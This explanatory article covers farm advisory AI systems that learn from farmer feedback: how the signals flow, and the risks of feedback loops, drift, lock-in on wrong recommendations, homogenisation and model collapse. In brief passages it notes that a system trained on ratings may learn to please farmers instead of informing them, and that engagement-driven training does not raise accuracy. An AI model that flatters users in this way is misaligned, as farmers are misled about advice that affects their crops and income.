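# Farm advisory AI that learns from farmer feedback: feedback loops, drift and monitoring

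## How farm advisory systems work and how farmer feedback reaches them

A farm advisory system is software that advises farmers by chat, phone call, text message or app on questions such as when to plant, what to spray or how to feed a dairy cow. It supplements agricultural extension, in which governments and charities send trained advisers, called extension agents, to farmers. These agents are scarce in poorer countries. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) reports that India has about 200,000 public agents, one for roughly every 1,150 farmers, and that they reach only 10% of farm households. Kenya has about one agent for every 5,000 farmers.

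Since 2023, developers have built many such systems around large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. One of the best documented is FarmerChat, from the non-profit Digital Green. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) reports that, as of 2024, it had answered some 300,000 questions from 15,000 users in four countries. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reports that it had over 1 million users across India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil by February 2026.

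India's government runs a chatbot called Kisan e-Mitra, which had answered more than 9.3 million queries by December 2025 and takes over 8,000 a day in 11 languages, according to the Press Information Bureau. Many of those queries probably have little to do with crops, since an answer to the Parliament of India describes the chatbot as a helper for questions about a cash-transfer scheme. Bharat-VISTAAR, which the government launched in February 2026, is closer to a farm adviser. Farmers can call a short number from any mobile phone and talk to an AI assistant about farming, market prices or government schemes, according to Free Press Journal's *Bharat Vistaar agriculture AI tool launched in India*. In November 2026 the state of Telangana was preparing to offer the service in Telugu, according to the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy.

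Farm advisory systems can record what farmers asked, how they rated the answers and, sometimes, what they did next. Developers can use these records to correct mistakes that no one foresaw before release and to keep the system from going out of date. But the system's earlier advice also affects what the records contain, so a system that learns from them may come to confirm that advice, or to please farmers instead of informing them.

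### From a phone call to an answer

Between 2023 and 2025, the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), funded by the Gates Foundation and run by the German development agency GIZ, supported five advisory systems in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. All five had roughly the same architecture. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) explains it through the example of a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who calls the service when the rains are late and asks in Swahili when she should plant.

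A speech-recognition model turns her audio into Swahili text, and a translation model turns the text into English. A classifier labels the question as one about beans that needs weather information, and the software requests a forecast from an outside provider. The language model receives the question, the forecast, and planting advice and calendars for Kenyan beans from the system's knowledge base, a collection of agricultural documents, and writes an answer. The translation model translates the answer into Swahili, a speech model reads it aloud, and the farmer hears it five to eight seconds after she asked.

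Engineers call the middle of this chain retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software splits the documents into passages in advance and stores each one as a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way, fetches the passages with the closest numbers, and gives them to the language model to use in its answer. RAG appeals to operators because staff can change what farmers hear about bean planting by replacing a document, without changing the model. They can also look up which passage an answer drew on. Collis and colleagues point out that RAG still does not guarantee a correct answer, because the software may fetch the wrong passage or the model may add something that no passage contains.

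Errors can enter well before retrieval. In one of their examples, a Hindi speaker pronounces "mushroom" as *mushraum*, the software transcribes it as the similar-sounding word *machchharon*, and the translation model renders that as "mosquitoes". The farmer would be right to give the resulting irrelevant answer a thumbs-down, but that rating doesn't show whether the agronomy in the knowledge base is sound.

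*Bridging agronomic science and context specific farm-level advisory through generative AI* (Gakhar, Koo and colleagues, 2026) traces earlier farm software back to the expert systems of the 1980s, such as COMAX for cotton, in which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge as decision rules. After 2000, developers turned to models that learn to predict yields from data. A recommender built on such a model uses a field's soil and weather to estimate the yield for each seed variety or fertiliser dose on a list, then ranks the options. The feedback is the farmer's harvest weight, which developers add to the training data as a new row, though only for the variety she planted. A chat system gives a few sentences of advice, with no single predicted number to check, and the quickest evidence about that advice is what the farmer then does on her phone.

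### What comes back from the farmer

Three kinds of signal can come back, and they differ most in how long they take.

| Signal | In the bean farmer's case | When it arrives | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit feedback | She rates the answer or complains about it | Seconds to days | Her opinion of the answer |
| Implicit feedback | She asks again, stops calling, or buys seed | Seconds to months | Her behaviour, from which developers infer an opinion |
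| Outcome data | Her bean yield, or seedlings lost to a dry spell | A season or more | The result on the farm, of which the advice is one cause among several |

FarmerChat collects explicit feedback as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a star rating and optional free text. Most of this reaches the developers before the farmer can know whether the advice was good. For example, she rates a planting date before she has planted anything.

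Implicit feedback takes no effort from the farmer, so there is far more of it than explicit feedback, but some users give much more of it than others. Singh and colleagues found in 2024 that in Kenya, about 35% of FarmerChat's users sent nearly 80% of the questions. The Kenyan users also included extension agents and "lead farmers", who pass advice on to their neighbours, so the person who rates an answer thumbs up or down may never see the crop.

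There is very little outcome data, which would settle most arguments about whether advice works. In January 2026, the AIEP partners were still preparing evaluations of the effect on yields and livelihoods. Instead, operators tend to have farmers' own reports of what they did. The Press Information Bureau reports that the Indian government sent AI-based forecasts of the 2025 monsoon rains to 38.8 million farmers by text message, and that between 31% and 52% of the farmers surveyed afterwards said they had adjusted their sowing or land preparation in response. These figures don't measure whether the farmers harvested more.

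### How a signal changes the system

The quickest route for feedback affects only one farmer. FarmerChat's software rephrases each new question using the conversation so far, without human review, so that a follow-up such as "how much per acre?" includes the crop when it reaches the retrieval step. A system can also remember details about each user between conversations, such as her crops or her last spray, and use them to adjust later answers.

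Retrieval produces more passages than the model can use, so the software has to rank them, and this ranking affects the answers every user gets. The software could move a passage up, without human involvement, whenever answers that draw on it earn good ratings. Singh and colleagues wrote in 2024 that farmers' ratings inform which content FarmerChat prioritises, but they did not specify whether software or staff do the reordering.

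People handle edits to the knowledge base, at least in the AIEP and FarmerChat accounts. The most useful feedback for these edits may be the questions the system failed to answer. FarmerChat failed to answer about a quarter of its questions in 2024, and two-thirds of those failures came from gaps in the content. Staff can fill such a gap by adding a document, without training the model, and the next farmer who asks will benefit. This was slow in the AIEP projects because qualified staff had to find each source, sometimes negotiate access to it, and check it by hand.

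Developers can also rewrite the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every question. For example, a lead farmer in Nyeri County asked FarmerChat's researchers for simpler English and less mathematics, and developers could address requests like these by adding a line to the prompt.

Retraining changes the model itself by altering its internal parameters. In the most common form, supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model a question with an approved answer and adjust the parameters to make that answer more probable. Digital Green does this with answers that agronomists have corrected, as Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*. Farmers supply the questions, and the most common ones get priority for review, but farmers do not judge the answers.

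A reward model makes it possible to train on verdicts in bulk. People compare two answers, *a* and *b*, to the same question, and a second model learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices. In the usual formula,

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means that about 88% of people would pick *a*. Developers then train the advisory model to write answers that score highly. This step runs without anyone reading the individual answers, so the results depend heavily on whose choices trained the reward model. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from farmers would teach it what farmers like. Digital Green's comparisons came from expert reviewers. The team used these comparisons to refine prompts and covered preference-based training in a companion paper.

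Farmers' questions also influence these systems through testing. Agronomists working with AIEP wrote reference answers to 114 questions, and developers score a model's output against those answers. Some of the 114 were common questions drawn from 28,896 that farmers had asked the five systems. If a team uses such a set to choose its next language model, farmers' past questions affect the choice even if no farmer rated anything.

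The most automated arrangement in the published farm literature comes from Ghana, and it runs on the judgements of extension officers. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Pezego-HITL*, built a pest-advice system that stores every answer an officer has approved. For each new question the software computes a similarity to the stored cases,

*s* = 0.6 × *s*(structure) + 0.4 × *s*(meaning),

where the first term scores how well the locations match and the second compares the descriptions of the damage. A mismatch in crop, pest or growth stage sets *s* to zero. If *s* reaches 0.83, the farmer receives the stored answer at once, and no officer looks at it again. With a perfect location match (a score of 1), the descriptions need a similarity of only 0.575. Officers' edits also feed back into the stored answers, the prompts and the search index. In a test on 1,240 simulated cases the system reused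 stored answers 59.6% of the time. Those were not real farmers' questions, so the share in daily use could be quite different.

eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes digital trade in developing countries, states that in most current deployments, extension agents or experts examine results before they reach farmers. That fits a service such as PaddyAI, a pilot in which the non-profit PxD uses AI to tailor messages to thousands of small groups of farmers while its agronomy staff oversee what goes out. It cannot be true of the call from Embu County, because eight seconds is too short for anyone to check an answer. In live chat and voice systems, experts mostly review the logs afterwards, which helps prevent errors in the next version of the system.

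Deployed farm systems learn from farmers, but mostly indirectly in the documented cases. Farmers' questions and complaints point to problems, and experts or developers decide what to change. No published account has turned up of a deployed farm system that retrains automatically on farmers' ratings. Such a system may well exist, since a company could run one without publishing anything about it.

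### Feedback loops and drift

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs affect the data that developers, or the software itself, later use to change it. FarmerChat offers a mild example. Many farmers asked only one question per topic because they found follow-ups hard to phrase, so in February 2024 Digital Green began to show suggested questions that they could tap. Singh and colleagues found that these suggestions accounted for over 45% of all interactions at peak periods. If tapped questions count towards the most common questions, which experts review first, the software's suggestions would help decide which topics get better answers, and topics that it never suggests would wait longer. This second half of the loop is an inference, and nobody has reported measuring it in FarmerChat.

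Drift is a change over time in the questions a system receives and their circumstances, in the right answers, or in how the system behaves (for instance, after a change of language model). Statisticians distinguish the first two by using *x* for a question together with its circumstances, such as crop, place and season, and *y* for the right answer.

Data drift is a change in P(*x*), the mix of questions and conditions. Questions about pests and diseases surged on FarmerChat in Kenya in March and April 2024, at the peak of the growing season. Such a shift can lower a system's overall accuracy even if the right treatment for each pest stays the same and no single answer gets worse. For example, a system that answers 90% of soil questions and 60% of pest questions correctly would be right 84% of the time if a fifth of the questions were about pests and the rest about soil, but 75% of the time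 if half were about pests.

Concept drift is a change in P(*y*|*x*), which means that the right answer to the same question changes. For example, last year's correct pesticide recommendation becomes wrong if a regulator withdraws the product or the pest becomes resistant to it. Singh and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that approvals and resistance patterns shift within one to three years, and that changing rainfall can invalidate old planting calendars. Their own architecture does not yet track how fresh each fact is. Stored answers can also become outdated. In a design like the Ghanaian one, a question about the same pest on the same crop would still match the approved answer after the product was withdrawn, and the farmer would keep receiving that answer until someone corrected the store. The farmer in Embu County may already have received outdated advice. She called because the rain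 was late, and part of the answer she heard came from a planting calendar.

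## The case for learning from farmers after release

Many developers think they should release an advisory system while it is still rough, then change it based on what farmers say and do. Collis and colleagues advise anyone building such a system to launch a minimum viable product, the simplest version that people can use, because use exposes practical problems that "may not surface during development". Waiting for a finished system also delays help for the many farmers whom public extension agents don't reach.

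### What tests before release miss

Some of the errors involve ordinary farm words. Two examples from the AIEP projects are the Hindi word for "mushroom", which became "mosquitoes", and the word for paddy, the rice crop. People spell it *dhaan* or *dhan*, and the translation models from Google and from Bhashini, the Indian government's language service, translate some of these spellings as "money". Collis and colleagues describe such words as edge cases that are frequent in farming but not in general use. A translation model can therefore do well on a general test of Hindi and still mistranslate the name of a farmer's main crop.

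They do not report how the teams found these two errors, and a careful tester with a list of crop names could have caught both. It is much harder to list in advance every way farmers pronounce and spell the names of their crops, but their calls provide examples every day. One AIEP team, led by the International Rice Research Institute, adjusted its speech-recognition models using recordings from the field. It also trained its question classifier on 6,000 call logs from an existing phone service for farmers.

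Tests before release are also poor at distinguishing good systems from slightly better ones. When agronomists scored several language models' answers to AIEP's test questions, they rated all the models highly, with no statistically significant differences between them. This is partly because many farming questions have no single right answer. The best fertiliser dose depends on what grew on the plot before, how much fertiliser the farmer has already applied and what she can afford, and a written test question rarely includes all of this.

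Farmers know these things about their own plots. In early 2025 the research company 60 Decibels surveyed 824 farmers who had used the five systems. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI*, report that half of those who had not applied the advice said they lacked money or could not get the inputs. A third of farmers said the information was not easy to understand. An agronomist could still have marked the same answers correct. The share who find the information hard to understand may be higher among small farmers generally, because less educated farmers were more likely to report difficulty and 30% of respondents had a university degree or similar qualification, far more than in that wider group.

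Some of the resulting fixes were simple. Farmers in Kenya and Bihar hesitated to call one service because they feared they would be charged, so the team told them by text message, and again at the start of each call, that it was free. Others did not know which number to call, so the team sent it out and printed flyers. After research with users, the team improved the style of the service's answers. It also began to shorten the material it sent to the language model, which reduced irrelevant information and costs.

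Early release exposes the first farmers to mistakes that later ones avoid, and Collis and colleagues themselves warn that wrong advice can do farmers serious material harm. Developers can reduce this risk by starting with users who are better able to notice a bad answer. FarmerChat's first users, in mid-2023, were more than 5,000 extension workers in five Indian states. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, which supports the project, these workers identified gaps between what farmers asked and what the content covered.

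### The missing middle

The usual way to test whether advice helps is a randomised trial, in which researchers give the system to some farmers and not to others and compare the results. The system has to stay much the same throughout the trial, often for a whole season or longer. The AIEP teams worked in 17 monthly rounds, or sprints, and most teams ran two-week cycles within these. Collis and colleagues acknowledge that so much change conflicts with a rigorous trial, which requires the intervention to stay constant. The team led by the rice institute changed its language model twice during development, so a long trial of its first version would have evaluated a system the team had already replaced.

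PxD (Precision Development) proposes a stage, which it calls the "missing middle", between testing the technology and paying for a large trial. In this stage, developers build, try out and refine the technology in short rounds, using farmers' feedback.

The first part assesses the model. Experts approve a set of questions and answers, a language model scores the chatbot against them, and an expert scores a subset to check the automatic scores. The second part examines how people use the chatbot. A small group of farmers or extension workers first tries it to find basic problems, such as not knowing where to type a question, while experts look for glaring errors in the answers. PxD requires this quick check, which is the closest thing in the framework to a safety gate. Once the chatbot passes, a larger and more varied group uses it, and the developers study farmers' experience, from how they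 hear about the tool to why they come back. The third part covers the technical system, including response times, breakdowns and connections to outside databases.

For the work with farmers, PxD suggests sitting beside them as they use the tool, having them try it in a controlled setting, and running A/B tests, in which developers randomly assign real users to one of two versions and compare the results. The findings can also change the first part of the framework. If farmers misunderstand answers that scored well, developers may have to add expert-approved questions that test for the problem.

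PxD used this method on a small scale in its work on the 2025 monsoon forecasts. In its annual impact report, PxD (2026) describes comparing several message wordings and formats in rounds of "test - learn - adapt". Farmers preferred forecasts that included plain terms such as "high", "medium" or "low chance". Even when a meteorologist has checked that a forecast is accurate, only the farmers who receive it can show whether they understand the message.

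Even with these rounds, PxD considers a rigorous evaluation in real conditions an essential last step before delivery at scale. It also warns that developers may listen mostly to the farmers who are easiest to reach, and so reinforce existing inequalities. When PxD published the framework, it was only beginning to test it in real settings, so there was not yet evidence that teams who follow it produce better advice.

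### How use changed FarmerChat

FarmerChat has the longest public record of such changes. An early version answered only from curated expert content. Sharma recounts in *How an AI-Based App Is Bridging the Information Gap for India's Farmers* that this left many farmers' questions unanswered, and Digital Green widened the sources. In ISDM's *Ask, and they receive*, Digital Green's head of products explains that the language model can now also answer from what it learned in training. For example, he says that if a farmer has used one pesticide and wants another, FarmerChat can recommend one even if the curated content does not contain the answer.

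This is probably the most consequential change to come from use of the system. Farmers get fewer refusals, but staff no longer have a vetted passage to check some answers against, and a wrong answer about pesticides can be dangerous. The unanswered questions showed that farmers needed more, but they could not show whether the new answers were right.

Other changes carry less risk. Farmers wanted to see the weather without asking every day, so Digital Green added a seven-day forecast to the app. Many also asked to hear answers instead of reading them.

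The largest revision came in the summer of 2026, when Digital Green rebuilt the assistant. Digital Green's *FarmerChat V2 is here, and farmers are asking more than ever* (2026) reports that when the team sat with farmers, the farmers chose voice before text. The new version asks a question or two before it answers, such as the size of the plot. Farmers in testing found this natural because a good shopkeeper does the same. Digital Green then compared use of the two versions in four countries.

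| Country | Share of people opening the app who asked a question, old → new | Questions per active farmer, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| India | 36.6% → 58.9% | 1.3 → 2.6 |
| Kenya | 37.7% → 55.8% | 1.4 → 2.2 |
| Ethiopia | 45.1% → 60.2% | 1.8 → 3.5 |
| Nigeria | 44.8% → 57.4% | 1.4 → 2.1 |

In a group of Kenyan farmers who had been the most active users, 14.8% were still using the new version in the tenth week, compared with 8.7% for the old one.

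The rise in questions per farmer is the weakest of these results. Digital Green does not explain how it counts questions. If it includes farmers' replies when the assistant asks something like "how many acres?", the figure would go up even if farmers wanted nothing more from the app. The first column is harder to dismiss this way, because a farmer has to ask something before the assistant can ask anything back. But the new version was also faster and better at understanding speech and photographs, and the comparison was between two periods, not between randomly assigned groups. The comparison is good evidence that farmers found the new version easier to start using, but it does not measure whether the answers became more accurate.

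A randomised trial may eventually provide more evidence of the effects on farming. The registration for *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* describes a study in Kenya in which researchers install FarmerChat on some farmers' phones and measure outcomes including knowledge and adoption of good practices. It lists the intervention as running from November 2025 to the end of December 2026. During that period, Digital Green released the new version in every country it serves, so unless it kept the trial's farmers on the old one, the results will combine the effects of two quite different assistants.

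Samagra, an Indian organisation that works with state governments, improved its chatbot in a different way. Verma (2025), in *Evolution of a farmer-facing chatbot*, reports that early prototypes in two states were just over 50% accurate. The software confused general questions with questions about pests, and often gave advice that did not fit the farmer's district. Samagra rebuilt the classifier in two stages, labelled its content by crop, place, season and growth stage, and added daily weather advice and a tool for finding nearby dealers. Verma reports 95% accuracy after six months, but does not explain how either figure was measured.

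In places, this history supports expert review more than learning from farmers. Samagra's agricultural experts found the faults in internal testing, and the government department asked for the weather and dealer features. If the figures are roughly right, a team can fix a great deal before it draws on farmers' reactions.

### Farmers as a source of knowledge

Some researchers in agricultural extension want farmers not only to find faults in an advisory system but also to contribute knowledge that its builders lack. Samagra started from nearly the opposite position. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to deliver advisory to farmers* (2023), it described advice rooted in practices passed down through generations as "often inefficient" and cut off from scientific progress. *Asking the right questions*, from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), warns against this kind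 of "deficit-based assumption", in which farmers lack knowledge and outsiders can supply it with the right content.

High, Singh and Nemes (2026) apply the criticism to FarmerChat in *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension*, a case study in the *Journal of Development Policy and Practice*. Namita Singh also led the 2024 paper on the system, so the criticism comes partly from people who know it well. The researchers combined FarmerChat's usage records with interviews, phone surveys and 15 group discussions in Kenya. They concluded that the system was still mostly "knowledge-first", meaning that experts put in content and farmers received it.

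Their argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of learning. In single-loop learning, people get better at what they are already doing. In double-loop learning, they also question the goals and assumptions behind it. Suppose many farmers ignore a recommendation to buy a fertiliser. With single-loop learning, a team might reword the message until more farmers follow it. With double-loop learning, the team would also ask whether the recommendation makes sense for people who have no cash at planting time. A log of questions about fertiliser doses will not reveal that problem by itself, because farmers who think the whole plan is unsuitable may stop asking.

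FarmerChat's record gives this some support. Early feedback showed that some answers were too technical and some recommended products farmers could not buy. High and colleagues found that generic advice and difficult language were relatively easy to improve over time, but assumptions about what farmers could obtain remained a significant problem. This is roughly what one would expect if the system's builders were mostly doing single-loop learning.

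High and colleagues also think farmers lost a chance to discuss advice with each other in the move from video to chat. Digital Green used to show groups of farmers videos of people from their own communities, and the viewers could discuss whether a practice would work on their land. A chatbot answers one person, who may have nobody nearby to disagree with it. They therefore want places, online or in person, where farmers can compare and criticise the advice, and ways for farmers to add their own knowledge to the shared content.

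The study does not test whether farmers with such a system harvest more. Some of the case for it is ethical and concerns who decides what counts as knowledge. Farmers can also be wrong about pests and soils, as Samagra would point out. The disagreement is about what a developer should conclude when a farmer rejects advice. The farmer may have misunderstood it, or she may know something about her field that makes it bad advice, and the developer cannot tell which without asking her.

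### What the case depends on

Learning from farmers after release works only if what they say and do is evidence of how good the advice is. For many of the faults described here, it clearly is. A farmer is the best judge of whether she understood an answer, and she knows whether the local shop sells a recommended product. She is much less able to judge a pesticide dose before she has used it.

Even farmers' trust is an ambiguous sign of good advice. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports that in early field tests by IFPRI and Digital Green, farmers trusted FarmerChat more when its advice matched their practical experience and what other advisers had told them. Trust is therefore a sign of good advice when that experience is sound, but correct advice may lose trust when it contradicts a common, harmful practice. Greater use doesn't establish that advice is accurate either. Meta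 increased engagement by training chat models on users' reactions, but engagement doesn't measure accuracy.

Someone must also interpret the signals. A rise in questions about a pest could mean there is an outbreak, or that the first answer did not work and farmers are asking again. These call for different responses, so a team needs someone who knows the crop and the season to tell which it is, and someone who can change the software in response. Few farmers use the rating buttons, and High and colleagues report that the free-text comments were hard to interpret. The AIEP teams had agronomists and engineers, but Collis and colleagues describe a shortage in the development sector of product managers, who decide what to change next.

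## The case that a system trained on its own advice reinforces its errors

Farmers can report harvests only for what they planted, so even a team that interprets every signal correctly can be misled. If a system recommends one seed variety over another, most of the harvest records it receives are for the recommended one. Retraining on those records improves the estimate for that variety but leaves the estimate for the other unchanged.

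### How an early mistake lasts

In an invented example, a system recommends whichever of two varieties, A or B, has the higher estimated yield. On the farms it serves, A truly yields 2.0 tonnes per hectare and B yields 2.2. The system's first estimates come from trials of ten plots per variety, in which A happens to average 2.1 and B 1.9, so it recommends A. Each season 90 farmers follow the advice and report harvests that average 2.0.

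| | Plots of A | Estimate for A (t/ha) | Plots of B | Estimate for B (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early trials | 10 | 2.10 | 10 | 1.90 |
| After 1 season | 100 | 2.01 | 10 | 1.90 |
| After 10 seasons | 910 | 2.00 | 10 | 1.90 |
| True yield | | 2.00 | | 2.20 |

The estimate for A falls to 2.0 and stays there, still above 1.9, so the system recommends A for good and each farmer loses 0.2 tonnes per hectare every season. All the reports were accurate, and more of them would not change the recommendation. Ordinary monitoring would also miss the problem. A developer who compared predicted harvests with actual ones would see the error shrink from 0.1 tonnes to almost nothing, because nobody plants the variety whose yield the system has wrong.

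Some early mistakes correct themselves. If the trial averages had been 2.3 for A and 2.1 for B, the system would have recommended A only until its estimate for A fell below 2.1, and then switched to B. The error lasts when the estimate for the better variety is lower than the true yield of the one farmers already grow. If the trial averages have a standard error of 0.15 tonnes, B's average will be below 2.0 about 9% of the time. With larger trials and a standard error of 0.10, this falls to about 2%.

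Even accurate trial results can become outdated. Suppose A did yield 2.1 to B's 1.9 at first, but drier seasons then lower A's yield to 2.0 and raise that of B, a drought-tolerant variety, to 2.2. The harvest reports show A's small decline but contain nothing about B, so the system ends up making the same wrong recommendation even though no one made a mistake.

### When a system gets stuck

Researchers study this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses one machine and sees only what that machine pays. A player is greedy if it always picks the machine that looks best so far. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows that whether a greedy player gets stuck depends on whether there is a "decoy". A decoy is a false account of the payoffs that is right about one inferior option and makes that option look best. In the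 example, the decoy is the belief that A yields 2.0 and B yields 1.9. This belief is right about A, so harvests of A will never reveal that it is wrong about B, however many farmers grow A.

If the player cannot rule out a decoy in advance, it has some chance of getting stuck permanently, and its expected losses grow in proportion to time. Slivkins and colleagues note that this chance may be very small. Without a decoy, the player recovers. For instance, if the developers knew that the two yields add up to 4.2, they could infer from a settled yield of 2.0 for A that B yields 2.2.

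A system can also get stuck on the wrong fertiliser dose, although the risk looks smaller than with varieties because a harvest at one dose gives some information about nearby doses. Agronomists often describe yield as a curve that rises with the dose, levels off and then falls. If every farmer applies exactly 60 kg per hectare, the system learns the height of the curve at 60 kg but not its slope. Many curves pass through that point, including some that peak there. Slivkins and colleagues found that greedy algorithms, which always choose the option that looks best so far, can get stuck on a worse option in almost all problems of this type, where the payoff is a polynomial function of the choice. In practice, farmers often apply more or less than the advised dose, which would reveal the slope if the system recorded the doses they used.

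Differences between fields can also help. A system that recommends B on sandy soil and A on clay collects evidence about both A and B. Slivkins and colleagues show that a greedy player can succeed when circumstances vary enough and payoffs follow a simple linear formula. A player that assumes only that similar circumstances give similar payoffs can again get stuck in almost all cases. So harvests of B on sand will correct the estimate for B on clay only if the developers have a roughly correct formula that connects the two soils.

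*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that a greedy player gets "free" exploration when it has many options, because it switches to another after a disappointing result. A system advising a farmer who chooses among the three or four varieties in the local shop gets much less of this exploration.

People can get stuck in the same way without any software. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) analyses people who choose one after another, each seeing all the earlier results, and finds that they can fail to learn which option is best. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), proofs from 2023 show that such failures can remain substantially likely even after many initial samples. Farmers who copy the best-looking field in the village may therefore miss variety B. But separate villages will probably make different mistakes, and farmers can notice when the next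 village does better, whereas a system that serves a million farmers could recommend the same wrong variety to all of them.

### Users who become more alike

The idea that retraining makes users more alike comes largely from simulations of online shops and film sites. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. In each round, every user chose one item, based partly on her own taste and partly on how high the item ranked in her recommendations. No user chose the same item twice, and new items kept arriving.

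They measured the similarity between two users as the share of items both had chosen, out of all the items either had chosen. They then compared this with the similarity under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes. The comparison matters because some similarity is desirable. Two farmers with the same soil and rainfall, for example, should perhaps plant the same variety. Homogenisation is the extent to which users' choices become more alike than their interests or conditions warrant.

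With a recommender trained only once, users of the simulated site became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. When the recommender was retrained every round for 90 rounds, every method except random recommendation made users too similar, and the excess kept growing without making them better off. Users who benefited less than they would have from ideal recommendations were generally also the most homogenised. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) likewise found, using film ratings, that the loop generally affects users in a minority group more strongly. A farmer with unusually salty soil might be in a similar position if neighbours' harvests dominate the data.

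Chaney and colleagues also identified a problem with testing new recommenders on past behaviour, as developers often do. Users produced that behaviour under the old recommender, so the test favours new systems that resemble the old one. In the two-variety example, if a new model correctly recommended B, there would be almost no harvests of B to show that it was right.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, treated a user's tastes as changing rather than fixed. They measured how far her interest in each item at time *t*, μₜ, had moved from its starting point, using the distance ‖μₜ − μ₀‖. They call the system weakly degenerate if this distance eventually exceeds any limit, even if it sometimes shrinks again, and strongly degenerate if it eventually exceeds any limit and stays above it. Degeneracy means that the user develops extreme likes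 or dislikes that she did not have at the start.

In their simulation, a recommender showed one user five items at a time from a list of 100. Each click or failure to click changed her interest in that item a little. Under every recommender except a random one, both her strongest interests and the items she saw soon narrowed to about five. They examined three influences on the speed:

- **Accuracy:** A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly narrowed them faster than two that had to learn them.
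- **Exploration:** Random variation in the recommendations generally slowed the process, but a little of it added to the perfectly informed recommender sped things up, because it uncovered items whose appeal would grow fastest.
- **New options:** A steady supply of new items could stop the process for recommenders that explored, because no single item had to appear indefinitely. It did not save the perfectly informed one.

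This model describes farmers' interests better than it describes how their crops perform. Repeated advice about fertiliser might lead a farmer to ask more about fertiliser, but clicking on a maize variety does not raise its yield. Advice followed by thousands of farmers can change prices or pest numbers, but that is a different kind of effect. New options also appear much more slowly in farming, where breeders need years to produce a variety. Jiang and colleagues considered one user and unrelated items, so they could not examine whether users became more alike.

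In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) started with about a million real Amazon purchases by 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories. They used the first six months to set up seven recommenders, then simulated 24 months of shopping with monthly retraining. They also varied how often shoppers followed the recommendations, from never to always.

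As shoppers followed more recommendations, each one spread their purchases more evenly across categories, but under most of the recommenders the shoppers as a group concentrated on fewer categories. The same could happen on farms. If four farmers each grow a different crop (maize, millet, sorghum and cassava) and an advisory system persuades all of them to grow maize and beans, each farmer goes from one crop to two, while the village goes from four crops to two. An operator who tracked only the average number of crops per farm would report an improvement.

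Similarity between shoppers rose by as much as 110% with LightGCN, which ended up recommending only the 20 most popular categories, but fell by up to 33% with NeuMF. NeuMF was also the most accurate of the seven recommenders, so greater accuracy doesn't always make users more alike, though Jiang's perfectly informed recommender might suggest that it does. Under both models, the variety of purchases changed little among shoppers who bought least. Barlacchi and colleagues suggest that the models had learned too little about these shoppers to give them useful recommendations. A smallholder who buys seed once a year is more like them than like the heavy buyers. The simulated shoppers also ignored price, which few smallholders could do.

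### When many farms share one model's errors

When farms make similar choices, mistakes do more damage. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Belgaid, 2026) examines this for Moroccan barley, maize and wheat. It splits each recommendation's error into a part shared by all users of a model and a part specific to the farm. The farm-specific errors tend to cancel out because some farms apply too much fertilizer and others too little, but the shared error does not.

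Suppose the shared part makes up a quarter of the average squared error on each farm, and 10,000 farms use the same model. The squared error of the farms' average recommendation, as a fraction of the error on one farm, is then

0.25 + 0.75 / 10,000 ≈ 0.25,

so nearly all of it comes from the shared part. Belgaid assumes that such collective errors carry a cost of their own, for example through pollution, and calculates what would happen if an adviser assigned different models to different farms. Even with a limit on how much average accuracy the farms could lose, modelled losses fell by between 11% and 42%, depending on the crop.

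These percentages depend on numbers that Belgaid chose for illustration, including a heavy weight on collective errors. His benchmark also measures agreement with an existing fertiliser tool, not with harvests. The more useful result is that the benefit practically disappears when the different models make nearly the same mistakes. Two chatbots that use the same language model and government planting guide may therefore give farmers little protection against a shared error.

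Hedden and Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), warn against condemning shared algorithms because the word "monoculture" suggests a field of one crop, which a single disease can destroy. They doubt several of the usual objections but find one more compelling, that using a single algorithm is worse for gathering information. In the two-variety example, if some farmers had used a rival service that recommended B, their harvests would have exposed the error, provided that someone compared the two sets of records.

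### When a model's own text comes back

An advisory system can also learn from its own advice even when no farmer acts on it. Developers may train a new model on answers that an older one wrote, or staff may add AI-written documents to the knowledge base. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2023 and 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output get worse, an effect now widely known as "model collapse".

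Part of the explanation is sampling, which removes rare cases first. If a rare pest accounts for 1% of farmers' questions, a random sample of 100 questions has a 37% chance of containing none about it. A model trained only on such a sample will write text that never mentions the pest, and the next model, trained on that text, cannot recover it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves for a simplified statistical model that collapse is unavoidable if developers train only on generated text, but that they can avoid it by keeping the generated share below a limit.

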